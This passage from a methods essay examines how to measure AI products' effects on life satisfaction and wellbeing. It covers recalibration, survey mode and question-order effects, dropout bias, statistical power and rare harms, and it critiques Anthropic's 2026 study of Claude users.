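New Zealand's visa lottery for people from Tonga selected applicants at random, so Stillman and colleagues (2015) could compare successful applicants with unsuccessful ones. The migrants' real incomes had risen considerably, yet they placed themselves no higher on a ladder from the poorest to the richest than those who had stayed behind. But they placed themselves about 0.75 steps higher than they remembered being in Tonga. Prati and Senik report that Stillman and colleagues attributed this contradiction to recalibration: migration had improved people's circumstances and also shown them a much richer society to compare themselves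 with.

AI systems could have a similar effect. For example, a tutor that helps an adult move into a better-paid profession also gives them better-paid colleagues to compare themselves with, while the control group in a trial keeps its old jobs and standards. The trial would understate the tutor's benefit if the new colleagues only led users to report lower scores for the same level of satisfaction, but would measure it correctly if they made users feel less satisfied. A trial can also overstate the benefit, and a later section covers systems that raise scores by lowering people's expectations.

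The then-test is particularly risky here, because people who receive a treatment usually expect it to work. The psychologist Michael Ross described a study-skills course that did not improve anyone's skills. Students rated themselves the same before and after it, but afterwards remembered having started out worse. A then-test would have wrongly concluded that the course had helped and that the students' ratings had stayed the same only because their standards had risen. This error can be detected because skills can be tested, but life satisfaction has no such outside check. Asking both groups in a trial to recall their starting scores removes the errors they share, but not this one, because only the treated group has a reason to believe that it has improved.

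### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that contentment is a poor guide to deprived people's quality of life. People without hope of change may learn to want only what they can get and to take pleasure in small mercies, because constant dissatisfaction would be unbearable. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, just after the Bengal famine, in which widowers complained of poor or indifferent health far more often than widows, although widows were generally among the most deprived people in Indian society. An evaluator who relied on these answers would wrongly direct help to the widowers instead of the widows.

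If the widows felt as ill as the widowers but had learned not to say so, their answers contained a measurement error that calibration might correct. But they may have minded less, in which case their answers accurately reported how they felt. Sen's objection is then that feeling is the wrong thing to measure, and improving the scale can't settle that disagreement. Benjamin and colleagues also distinguish a survey answer from the quality of a person's life, which depends on a philosophical view of what makes a life good.

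One factual reply is that people do not generally adapt to deprivation. Poor countries score much lower than rich ones on the ladder, and the long-term unemployed do not regain their earlier satisfaction. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany and found that those who fell into poverty became less satisfied and remained so for as long as they were poor. This is strong evidence against complete adaptation to poverty, but it comes from people in a rich country who had previously been better off. Sen was mainly concerned with people who had been deprived all their lives, and no panel can measure their satisfaction before the deprivation began.

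Other replies are philosophical. Someone who thinks a good life is one that feels good can accept that a contented poor person has more wellbeing than an outsider would guess, and still want to help them for reasons of justice. L. W. Sumner offers a compromise in which a person's satisfaction with life counts as wellbeing only if it is informed and their own, not the product of pressure to accept their place. This condition would discount much of the contentment that worries Sen, but researchers cannot tell from a 0 to 10 answer who meets it.

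The objection matters most when a system informs people. Suppose an AI legal assistant tells factory workers that their employer has underpaid them for years. Their life satisfaction may well fall. By that score alone, the assistant has harmed them, but on Sen's view telling them may have been the first step towards something better. An evaluation in such a setting should also record whether people recover their wages, and continue long enough for them to do so.

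### How long to follow people

A single early measurement is the worst choice because it catches the effect near its peak. Two measurements are not enough either. In the trial with gains of 0.4 at one month and 0.1 at twelve, estimates of the benefit over the following nine years can differ about fiftyfold. If the gain keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, those years will add only about 0.07 WELLBYs per person. If it has settled at 0.1, they will add 0.9. If the whole decline came from recalibration and the real gain stays at 0.4, they will add 3.6.

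Only further measurements can separate the first two cases, so trials should measure wellbeing several times during the first year and continue until the difference between the groups stops changing. How long that takes will vary. Marriage and widowhood affected life satisfaction for years, so twelve months is a reasonable minimum for a system meant to change how people live, such as a tutor or a companion they use daily. An evaluator who stops earlier can report the effect during the trial but has little basis for projecting it beyond that period.

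Following people for longer does not distinguish the second case from the third. Researchers need to ask both groups calibration questions before anyone receives the system and again at each later measurement. If a trial did not include these questions, researchers can still report the total benefit under both explanations. In this example, the total is 0.23 or 0.37 WELLBYs between the first month and the twelfth, if the reported gain fell steadily.

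The control group also has to go without the system long enough to show whether an effect lasts. Many app trials promise the product to a waiting-list control group after a few weeks, and once the controls start using it, nobody can tell how long the original effect would have lasted. Developers who cannot withhold a system for a year could release it to randomly chosen regions or workplaces at different times, with gaps long enough to observe whether the first gains fade.

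## Survey mode, question order, timing and who answers

Scores can change even when people's wellbeing and their standards stay the same. People may answer more cheerfully on the phone than on a web form, or more gloomily after questions about politics, and those who answer a second survey may differ from those who answered only the first. A way of asking that lifts everyone's answers raises the shifter *a* in the reporting function. This effect does not average out as slips and passing moods do, so surveying a million people instead of a hundred does not reduce it.

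*Theory and validity of life satisfaction scales* concludes that researchers can control the influence of question order, current mood and survey mode in most cases. But they have to plan for this before they collect the data.

### Survey mode

A mode effect is a difference in answers that comes from how researchers give the survey. Many people are more reluctant to tell an interviewer that their lives are going badly than to say so on a web form. People can also see the whole of a written scale, but have to remember a spoken one.

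In 2014 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, randomly assigned about 3,000 members of its panel to answer the same questions by phone or online. On the phone, 62% said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% online. For social life, the figures were 43% and 29%. Because assignment was random, the survey mode must explain most of these gaps.

Phone and face-to-face interviews also give different results, although both involve an interviewer. Dolan and Kavetsos (2016), in *Happy talk*, compared the two in the UK's Annual Population Survey from April 2011 to March 2012, the first year it included the ONS4 questions. People consistently reported higher wellbeing on the phone. However, interview mode was not randomised. Interviewers generally visited a household first and phoned it in later rounds, so many people interviewed by phone had already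 agreed to continue. If contented people are more willing to do so, part of the gap reflects who answered.

Dolan and Kavetsos also found that life circumstances tended to matter more to reported wellbeing in face-to-face interviews than in phone interviews. This is harder to deal with than a phone effect that raises everyone's scores equally. If a trial phones everyone in both arms, an equal increase cancels out, but phoning may still shrink the measured effect of a real improvement in people's circumstances, much as it would shrink if respondents used only a narrow range of the scale.

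Because of the pandemic, the ONS stopped face-to-face interviews in March 2020 and began collecting the Annual Population Survey by phone. The ONS also asks the ONS4 in its Opinions and Lifestyle Survey, which most people complete online, and warns against comparing the two sets of figures directly. Average life satisfaction has usually been lower in the online survey. This fits Pew's result, but the two surveys also reach different people, so the gap does not isolate the effect of survey mode.

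A change in the mix of survey modes can look like a change in wellbeing. If people answer 0.3 points higher on the phone than online, and a survey goes from 20% phone interviews to 60%, the average rises by 0.12 points (0.3 × 0.4) even if wellbeing hasn't changed. Researchers can best prevent this by keeping the mode the same at every measurement. If the mode has to change, they can randomly assign people to the old and new modes for a while and use the difference in scores to link the two series.

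Companies that make AI products can easily change the survey mode partway through a study by emailing a baseline questionnaire and then having the assistant ask the follow-up questions. People may be more polite to an assistant they like than to a form, and a control group without the assistant could not answer through it. Both groups should fill in the same form, outside the product.

### Question order

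A question can bring to mind a subject that affects the next answer. Strack, Martin and Schwarz showed this in 1988 by asking students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The correlation between the two answers was −0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. Someone who saw only the second version would have concluded that dating was central to students' happiness. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) later combined many such experiments and found that order effects on life satisfaction are usually much smaller.

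Political questions are an exception. Gallup began interviewing about 1,000 Americans a day in January 2008, and at times it asked about politics just before the Cantril ladder. *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (Angus Deaton, 2012) examines a period when only a randomly chosen half of respondents got the political questions. Those who got them placed themselves roughly 0.6 steps lower on the ladder than those who didn't. This difference was far larger than the fall in the average during the worst months of the financial crisis. The effect also lasted well into the interview, changing people's answers about their feelings and their standard of living.

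A careless reader of the raw series could therefore have mistaken the effect of a questionnaire change for that of a national disaster. Gallup greatly reduced the problem by cutting most of the political questions and adding a transition question about whether people were satisfied with their personal life. This question shifted their attention from the country back to themselves before they answered the ladder question.

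Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, argued that the size of the effect depends on how people answer the political question, because thinking about the state of the country depresses people who are unhappy with it more than people who are content with it. If so, researchers cannot simply add 0.6 to every affected score, because the right correction will vary with the political mood and between the government's supporters and opponents.

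The same thing could happen in a survey about technology. If a questionnaire asks whether AI threatens people's jobs and then how satisfied they are with life, the second answer may partly reflect the first. In a randomised trial, a shift that is equal in both arms cancels out, but the same question can remind people in the two arms of different things. For example, "How often did the assistant help you this week?" brings small successes to mind only for people who have the assistant.

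The simplest remedy is to ask about life as a whole before anything else, as the OECD's guidelines have long advised. When researchers can't change an existing survey's order for everyone, they can give a random part of the sample the other order and report how much the answers differ.

### Weather, weekdays and news

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore (1983) ran the best-known experiment on how the timing of a survey affects answers. Their interviewers phoned students on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students called on sunny days rated their satisfaction well over a point higher on a 10-point scale, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current mood as evidence of how their life is going, and discount it once they notice that the weather caused it.

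The experiment involved only 84 people in six conditions, and an estimate from such small groups can be far too large. If its result were generally true, life satisfaction scores would be of little use.

Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does life seem better on a sunny day?*, compared the daily weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans from all 50 states, interviewed over five years. Most weather conditions were unrelated to their answers. The few effects they found were so small that only a sample of that size could reveal them.

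Weather may affect mood only weakly, so this result alone does not show that mood has no influence. *The effect of mood on judgments of subjective well-being* (Yap, Wortman and colleagues, 2017) tests mood more directly and reports nine attempts to repeat the earlier findings in other forms. The effects on life satisfaction were generally small and inconsistent, even though the samples were larger than those in the classic studies. A bad mood may lower someone's answer slightly, but people do not seem to judge their whole lives by how they feel when surveyed.

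Questions about recent feelings are, as they should be, more sensitive to timing than questions about life as a whole. In *Weekends and subjective well-being*, Helliwell and Wang (2014) used Gallup's daily interviews to compare days of the week. Americans reported more happiness, enjoyment and laughter at weekends, and less worry, sadness and anger. Their ladder ratings did not vary with the day. The weekend effects on feelings were twice as large for people in full-time paid work as for everyone else. Much of the weekend effect came from the extra time people spent with friends and family.

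An evaluator who uses the ONS questions on happiness and anxiety "yesterday" therefore has to account for the day of the week. People interviewed on a Monday describe their Sunday. If an app collects its baseline answers on Thursdays and its follow-up answers on Mondays, it will seem to have improved its users' mood even if it had no effect. Spreading both surveys evenly over the week removes this error.

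Large public events can also shift life evaluations temporarily. In Deaton's data, Americans rated their lives much lower around the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in autumn 2008, but their ratings had largely recovered by the end of 2010, although unemployment was still high. Dolan, Kavetsos and colleagues (2019) surveyed 26,000 residents of London, Paris and Berlin over three summers and found that the 2012 Olympics raised Londoners' wellbeing during the Games, with little sign of a lasting benefit.

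The Olympics study could separate the effect of the Games from the effects of other events that summer because people in Paris and Berlin answered at the same time. A trial's control group allows the same separation if researchers survey both arms on the same dates. A before-and-after study without a control group doesn't allow it, and spreading the interviews over the week doesn't remove the effects of a recession or the start of a school year.

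### Refusal, self-selection and dropout

The people who answer a survey are never quite a random sample of the population researchers want to study. Some refuse, some cannot be reached, and some take part because the subject interests them or the payment is worth their time. This distorts an average only if the missing people would have answered differently, which researchers usually can't check because they don't have those people's answers.

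Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin (2013) compared easy-to-reach and hard-to-reach respondents in the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers, which record how many calls it took to reach each person. Women were happier than men among people who were easy to reach, but less happy than men among people who were hard to reach. Researchers who stopped after a few calls could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from those who kept calling. Weighting the sample to have the right proportion of women and men would not have helped, because the easily reached women did not represent women who were harder to reach.

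Dropout from a follow-up survey can be worse, since the change that researchers want to measure may be what makes people leave. Suppose 1,000 people use an AI companion. At the start, 600 rate their life satisfaction at 7 and 400 rate it at 5. Six months later, 300 of the less satisfied users have fallen to 4 and everyone else's rating is unchanged. Those 300 have lost interest in the product and don't answer the second survey.

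| Who counts | First survey | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 users | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Everyone who answered each survey | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Only the 700 who answered both | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The company could announce a gain of half a point even though nobody has improved and the true average has fallen by 0.3. Comparing only the people who answered both surveys would remove the false gain but still miss the decline.

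Weighting does not recover the decline either. Of the 400 people who started at 5, only 100 remain, so a statistician might count each of them four times. The average then comes out at 6.2 on both dates, because the 100 who stayed are the ones who did not get worse. Weighting works only if the people who left changed in the same way as those who stayed and had the same starting scores and characteristics, which was not the case here.

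Following up with some of the people who left does work. If researchers picked 60 of the 300 at random, persuaded all of them to answer one question and counted each answer five times, they would recover the true average of 5.9. This costs money and rarely succeeds completely, but researchers can learn more from 60 people who left than from hundreds more who stayed.

Dropout can also undo the balance created by random assignment. If the unhappiest people assigned to a chatbot find it annoying and leave the trial, while equally unhappy people in the control group stay, the two groups are no longer alike. Trials should therefore report how many people left each arm and their scores at the start, and should keep surveying participants who stop using the product.

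### Anthropic's study of Claude users

Most of these problems appear in Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026), which covers about 2,000 users of the company's AI assistant, Claude. Its main finding is that users' wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, according to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). The questions covered life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and people's sense of their own capabilities. Among those who answered twice, only the capabilities score changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24. Anthropic's researchers say they cannot tell whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing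 affects AI use, or something else affects both.

Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic*. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, puts the questions' internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) between 0.60 and 0.69. Alpha is higher when answers to the questions in a set agree more closely, and researchers often want at least 0.70. A low alpha means more random error, which weakens correlations. If we treat an alpha of 0.65 as the reliability of a score, a true correlation of 0.20 with time spent on Claude would appear as about 0.16 (0.20 × √0.65). Random error of this size therefore can't explain why the study found almost no relation between time and wellbeing.

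The comparison between how people use AI and how much they use it has a more serious problem. Anthropic took the amount of use from account records but asked people how deliberately they used AI. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will score high on both deliberate use and wellbeing, so the two will be correlated even if nothing in that person's life connects them. This habit doesn't affect account records. The strongest link that 凤凰网 reports, 0.36 between deliberate use and self-knowledge, is probably too large for general rating habits to explain fully, because ratings of pictures only weakly tracked ratings of people's own lives in Benjamin and colleagues' data. But the two measures are also close in meaning, since someone who says they know their own mind is likely to say that they use AI on purpose. A few calibration questions would have shown how much of the link comes from how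 people use the scale.

It is unclear what people counted as their capabilities when they rated them. Those who said that one of their skills had deteriorated did not rate their capabilities significantly lower than others did. According to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？*, 钛媒体's summary of the report, Anthropic suggests that people may now include what they can do with AI. A programmer who can no longer write code by hand but finishes the same projects might then give the same rating as before. The study had no objective test of skill to detect such a loss.

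About 70% of the users surveyed in March said that their lives were going well or very well, which Anthropic describes as similar to the general public in the United States and worldwide. The figures for the public come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, in which interviewers asked people between 2017 and 2022 to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Anthropic calls the comparison approximate because it depends on which of those ratings count as a life going "well". Moving the cutoff from 7 to 8 would change the result considerably.

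Anthropic's participants also differed from the general public. They were paid volunteers, and heavy users and subscribers to paid plans were overrepresented. If they earned more than the average person, we would expect them to be more satisfied with their lives regardless of Claude, so a score equal to the public's could mean that they were less satisfied than other people with similar incomes. The differences in wording, date and survey mode could also make the comparison meaningless. The score does make widespread distress among these users unlikely, but it can't show whether Claude had helped or harmed them.

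Anthropic mentions the time of year as a possible reason for the decline in the youngest group. Many young people start a course or a job in September, so someone who felt competent among familiar classmates or colleagues in March may feel like a beginner six months later, whether or not they use AI. Across all ages, however, the largest decline (0.12 points) was on a statement about building new skills and knowledge. This fits the explanation less well, because new students and employees should be doing that more than anyone. But students who answered in early September may have been thinking of a summer in which they learned little.

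Another survey in March 2027 would help, because comparing results twelve months apart removes any pattern that repeats every year. If the young users' scores recovered by then, the season would be the most likely explanation. If they did not, the cause could still be age, the job market or AI in general.

Anthropic found no evidence that changes in people's use of Claude explained changes in their capabilities scores. People who used Claude more had, if anything, slightly better scores, but that result was not significant under the study's strictest correction for testing many relationships.

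This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that more time with Claude makes people feel less able. It is weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because everyone in the sample was using it. If the spread of AI at work had lowered everyone's confidence by the same amount, comparing heavy and light users of Claude would not show it. The usage records also covered only personal accounts, so a person who moved their work to their employer's account would look like someone who had cut back.

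Asking people who do not use Claude the same questions in March and September could have revealed any seasonal dip, but non-users may differ from users in many other ways. Diario TI reports that Anthropic is preparing a study of young people that includes non-users. Random assignment deals with both seasonal changes and differences between groups, and it is feasible even for a product that people already rely on. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one.

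**Dropout.** Only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey, and those who had reduced their use of Claude were more likely to drop out. The fall in the average capabilities score from 4.21 to 4.12 compares the same 624 people at both dates, so it cannot come from a change in who answered, but it describes only those people. The average across the original group would not have fallen if the scores of the other 1,568 had risen by an average of just 0.04 points, and it would have fallen by about 0.15 if their scores had dropped by 0.18, twice the fall among those who stayed. The finding that life satisfaction held steady also describes only the people who answered both surveys.

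Losing people who cut back may also have distorted the link between use and wellbeing. If users who had both reduced their use and begun to feel worse were especially likely to leave, those who cut back and stayed would be unusually cheerful, and cutting back would look better for people than it was. If those who left had instead stopped using Claude because their lives had improved, cutting back would look worse than it was. Anthropic can see from its records how much those who left used Claude, but not how they felt.

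Anthropic could still find out whether the 1,568 people who left had fared differently from the 624 who stayed. It could offer a random sample of a few hundred of those who left a higher payment to answer only the four or five most important questions. Their answers would come some months late, so Anthropic would need to ask some of the 624 the same questions at the same time.

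## Why overall life ratings register small effects poorly

Average life satisfaction held steady among the people who answered both of Anthropic's surveys. Even if nobody had dropped out, a steady average could have hidden a real benefit or harm, because overall life ratings move very little in response to most things a single product can do. The product may affect only one part of life, or only a few of its users. Single answers also contain a lot of random error, and people can't report a gain smaller than one point on a whole-number scale.

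### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect that really exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on experiments in language technology, explains that power depends on the test, the significance threshold, the size of the true effect, the variance and the number of participants. For a trial with two equal arms, an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level requires

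*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*δ*²

where *n* is the number of people in each arm, *σ* is the standard deviation of their scores and *δ* is the true difference between the two averages. The standard error of that difference is *σ*√(2/*n*). A result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out for 80% of trials to get such a result. Setting *δ* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the formula.

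Suppose that life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 on the 0 to 10 scale and that an AI assistant raises the average by 0.05 points. A trial would need about 25,000 people per arm to detect that effect. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

Researchers can reduce the required sample size by asking the same question before the trial starts and adjusting for the answers. If the two scores correlate at *ρ*, this leaves 1 − *ρ*² of the variance unexplained. A correlation of 0.7 leaves 51% and cuts the required sample to about 12,800 participants per arm.

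That correlation is high for a single question. Schimmack and Oishi's review of earlier studies found that answers given a year apart correlated at about 0.5 for single questions and up to 0.7 for sets of several questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the trial still needs about 18,800 people per arm. Asking the question several times before the trial and averaging the answers would help, and it costs much less than recruiting thousands more people.

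### One part of life, or a few of the users

Suppose, as a simplification, that overall life satisfaction is a weighted average of satisfaction with different parts of life, and that satisfaction with finances has a weight of one tenth. If a budgeting assistant raises its users' satisfaction with their finances by 0.5 points, their overall satisfaction rises by 0.05. If both ratings have a standard deviation of 2, a trial measuring satisfaction with finances needs about 250 people per arm, while one measuring overall satisfaction needs about 25,000.

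If money really accounts for a tenth of how satisfied people are, the assistant improved their lives by only 0.05 points, so the small overall effect is not a fault of the scale. The narrow question about money is easier to answer, but it can't show whether other parts of their lives got worse as a result, for example through arguments at home about spending.

The average effect is also small when only a few users are affected, and it matches hardly any user's actual change. If 5% of users gain 0.5 points and the rest gain nothing, the mean effect is 0.025 points and the trial needs about 100,000 people per arm. A trial that enrolled only people who would benefit would need 250 per arm. If a share *p* of users responds, the required sample is 1/*p*² times as large as when everyone responds, or 400 times at 5%.

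Researchers can avoid much of this problem if they can tell in advance who is likely to benefit. For example, researchers testing a reading tutor should recruit people who struggle with reading. Picking out the beneficiaries afterwards is not a substitute, because people who turned out to use a feature heavily may differ from everyone else in ways unrelated to the feature.

Participants who ignore their assignment dilute the effect in the same way. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group to leave one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. The control group left for only the first week. Over the next five weeks, the treatment group still used the platform on 15 to 20% of days, compared with about 90% for the controls.

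In the Facebook experiment, assignment produced about 87% of the full change in use, so the researchers corrected their estimate to give the effect of staying away completely. The correction recovers the size of the effect, but it enlarges the standard error by the same proportion, so it does not restore the lost statistical power. A shortfall of that size raises the required sample by about a third.

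### Noisy answers and whole numbers

Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, asked 229 employed women in Texas the same questions on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. Their two life satisfaction answers had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.96 for household income. If the errors are random and independent, that correlation is the question's reliability, so 41% of the variation in answers is noise. Without that noise, the trial of the assistant would need about 14,800 people per arm instead of 25,000, which is still too many for most developers. Random error therefore matters, but much less than dilution does.

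At a reliability of 0.59, this noise shrinks an effect measured in standard deviations to about 77% (√0.59) of the size it would have without measurement error, so a product can look less effective in one trial than in another just because the first trial used a noisier question. The noise does not bias an effect measured in points.

Some of the 41% may be real change, since a person's life can get better or worse in two weeks. Lucas and Donnellan (2012), in *Estimating the Reliability of Single-Item Life Satisfaction Measures*, point out that methods based on repeated surveys usually count real but short-lived changes as error, which makes single questions look less reliable than they are. But real change can't explain all of it, because in an older study that Krueger and Schkade cite, people answered a life satisfaction question twice within an hour, and their two answers correlated at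 only 0.40 to 0.66.

Lasting differences in how people use the scale have the opposite effect and make the correlation too high, because they count as part of a person's true score.

In the Texas study, answers about one part of life were more consistent over time, with correlations of 0.74 for satisfaction with life at home and 0.68 for satisfaction with work. By asking about satisfaction with work, a trial of a workplace assistant could find a larger effect with less noise. Adding up answers to several questions also reduces noise, because their errors partly cancel. The five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale had correlations above 0.8 over two weeks to two months in three of the studies that Krueger and Schkade list, though others found lower correlations.

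Whole-number scales can still register small changes in a group's average. If everyone's satisfaction rises by 0.05 points, any one person will almost always give the same answer as before. But if people are spread evenly between the boundaries separating one answer from the next, about 5% will cross a boundary and report a full point more, raising the average by 0.05. Allcott and colleagues describe their result this way. Averaged over both platforms and three feelings, the effect was 0.038 of a step on a five-answer scale, equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

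Rounding answers to whole numbers adds only about 1/12 of a squared point to the variance. If the total variance is 4, the trial needs about 2% more people. The upper limit of the scale can increase the required sample size more. If a tenth of users already answer 10, they cannot report a gain, so a benefit of 0.05 points for everyone appears as an average gain of 0.045. The trial then needs nearly a quarter more people. Rounding is a much more serious problem for a system that tracks one person's weekly rating, because it has no other users' answers to average.

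### How large known effects are

An effect of 0.05 points is small, but perhaps not unusually so. In Benjamin and colleagues' first survey, unemployed people rated their life satisfaction about 0.32 standard deviations lower than otherwise similar people. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) combined 45 studies covering almost 117,000 people in low- and middle-income countries. The transfers raised subjective wellbeing by 0.13 standard deviations after an average of two years. Seven earlier experiments on giving up social media, including one by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues in 2020, had a weighted average effect of 0.11. In their much larger experiments of 2025, Allcott and colleagues found effects of 0.060 for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

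The table shows how many people a trial would need to detect effects of these sizes if it didn't adjust for their earlier answers. It also includes the average effect of psychological interventions such as mindfulness training, from a 2021 review of 419 randomised trials that Allcott and colleagues cite.

| What changed | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
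| Unemployment | Life satisfaction | 0.32 | 150 |
| Psychological interventions | Subjective wellbeing | 0.27 | 220 |
| Cash transfers | Subjective wellbeing | 0.13 | 930 |
| Giving up social media, earlier trials | Subjective wellbeing | 0.11 | 1,300 |
| Leaving Facebook | Happiness, depression and anxiety | 0.060 | 4,400 |
| Leaving Instagram | Happiness, depression and anxiety | 0.041 | 9,300 |
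| The invented AI assistant | Life satisfaction | 0.025 | 25,000 |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The unemployment estimate comes from a survey, and people who are out of work may have been less satisfied for other reasons. The Facebook and Instagram results are for feelings over the past four weeks, and the effects on life evaluation could be smaller or larger. Still, it would be surprising if a scheduling assistant or a better search tool raised people's overall satisfaction more than giving money to poor households does.

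Even very large trials can leave an effect of this size in doubt. The Instagram experiment had final answers from 13,480 people. Its result was significant on its own (*p* = 0.016), but not after the researchers adjusted for the 61 outcomes in their plan.

Small trials usually miss effects like these and exaggerate the ones they detect. If a developer tests the invented assistant on 1,000 people per arm, the chance of a significant result is about 9%. A significant estimate has to exceed about 0.175 points, which is 3.5 times the true effect, and about one significant result in 15 would point in the wrong direction. If journals and companies publish mainly significant results, the published effects will be much too large.

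Estimates from small samples can vary widely, as they did in the social media experiments. One with 151 people found an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, and another with 140 people found 0.47. The confidence intervals of the seven earlier experiments were on average 4.6 times as wide as the one for Facebook in 2025. The experiments also differed in length and participants, so chance may not explain all of the spread.

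Trials of AI products often have too few participants to detect small effects. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), a chatbot trial with 72 people, could reliably detect only large effects. *Bloom* (2025), a test of a language-model app for changing habits, was too small to detect small or moderate differences between groups.

### What a change on the WHO-5 means

The WHO-5 covers mood, energy and sleep over the past two weeks, so a product that affects any of these should change WHO-5 scores more than life ratings. If a sleep app raises the average answer to "woke up fresh and rested" by half a step, the total score rises by 2 points. Assuming a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 0.1 standard deviations, and a trial needs about 1,600 people per arm to detect this. The same app might have no detectable effect on how people rate their lives.

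In *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, Topp and colleagues (2015) reviewed 213 articles and concluded that the index works well as an outcome measure in clinical trials, which is good evidence that it responds to treatment. But clinical trials mostly test treatments meant to make ill or distressed people feel better, and a scale that detects recovery from depression may still miss an AI office assistant's effect on healthy people.

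*Web-Based Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Well-being*, a randomised trial with the WHO-5 as its main outcome, and *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, both use the usual 10-point threshold for a change that matters. This threshold describes a change in one person, and applying it to the difference between two averages can be misleading. If a fifth of users gain 12 points and the others gain nothing, the average rises by only 2.4 points. An evaluator who compared that average with the threshold would dismiss a product that had made a relevant difference to one user in five.

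The obvious alternative is to count the people who improve by at least 10 points, but many individual changes of 10 or 12 points are random error. With a standard deviation of 20 points and a reliability of 0.81, the figure cited in the study of surgical patients, the typical error in one score is 20 × √(1 − 0.81), or about 8.7 points. Because a change involves two scores, it has to reach about 24 points before we can be 95% sure that it is more than error. Counting is still useful in a trial, since the control group shows how many people cross the threshold by chance, but a chatbot shouldn't tell a user that their wellbeing has improved because their score rose by 12 points.

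Responsiveness to change therefore needs separate tests for groups and for individuals. Maheswaran, Weich and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a similar questionnaire in *Evaluating the responsiveness of the Warwick Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale (WEMWBS)* (2012), using data from twelve intervention studies. For groups, they used measures such as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. For individuals, they compared each person's change with the scale's measurement error.

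There is less evidence for choosing a threshold for ratings from 0 to 10. *What is a clinically relevant improvement on an 11-point single-item rating scale?* (2025) proposes 1.5 points for a question about immune fitness, while noting that the right threshold depends on what the question is about. Using 1.5 points for average life satisfaction would be a mistake, because the gap between unemployed people and others in Benjamin and colleagues' survey was only about 0.8 points, so unemployment would count as irrelevant.

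### Harm to one user in a thousand

Suppose a companion chatbot leaves most users as they were, but one in 1,000 becomes dependent on it, loses touch with friends and falls from 7 to 3 on life satisfaction. The average falls by 0.004 points. Detecting this would take about 3.9 million people in each arm of a trial. Among a million users, 1,000 would have suffered a loss several times larger than the gap in life satisfaction associated with unemployment.

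If everyone else gained 0.05 points, the average would rise by 0.046, and researchers running a trial large enough to detect the gain would report a success. The average would be correct, but it would not show that a small group had been badly hurt, however large the sample.

Counting large falls requires fewer people than comparing averages. Suppose 2% of the control group drop by 4 points or more over the year, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot or through random error, and the chatbot raises this to 2.1%. A trial would need about 315,000 people per arm to detect the difference, which is still impractical but is a twelfth of the number needed for the average.

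Measuring a specific outcome that rarely occurs for other reasons takes far fewer participants than using overall life ratings. If the harmed users end up in a psychiatric hospital and only one in 10,000 people in the control group does, roughly 9,400 people per arm are enough. But evaluators need to know what kind of harm to look for. Interviews with people whose scores fall sharply, and reports from users and doctors, can suggest possible harms to measure even when they can't prove that the chatbot was responsible.

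Comparing subgroups helps if the affected people share a trait that the researchers recorded. For example, leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for older women and for men were less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the evidence that the groups really differed was borderline (*p* = 0.062), so the result needs replication.

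Researchers can also compare the whole distribution of scores instead of the averages. *The worse the better?* (Ohrnberger, Fichera and colleagues, 2020) did this for a cash transfer programme in Malawi, estimating its effect on mental health at different points from the worst scores to the best. The method can show that a programme helps people with poor mental health more than others. It can't reveal harm so rare that we would expect fewer than one case among the study's 790 people.

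### "No effect" and "no effect large enough to detect"

When a trial finds no significant difference, the product may have almost no effect, or the trial may have been too imprecise to show whether it has one. The width of the confidence interval distinguishes the two. With 500 people per arm and an estimate of 0.02 points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.27. This trial can't rule out a benefit as large as that of the average cash transfer, or a harm of nearly the same size.

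*Annual Research Review*, a review of American cash programmes, reports that one-off payments during the pandemic showed no effects on depression, anxiety or psychological wellbeing. The money may still have made a difference that those studies were too small to detect. Romero (2021) estimates the average effect of transfers in high-income countries at 0.067 standard deviations, and a study needs about 3,500 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size.

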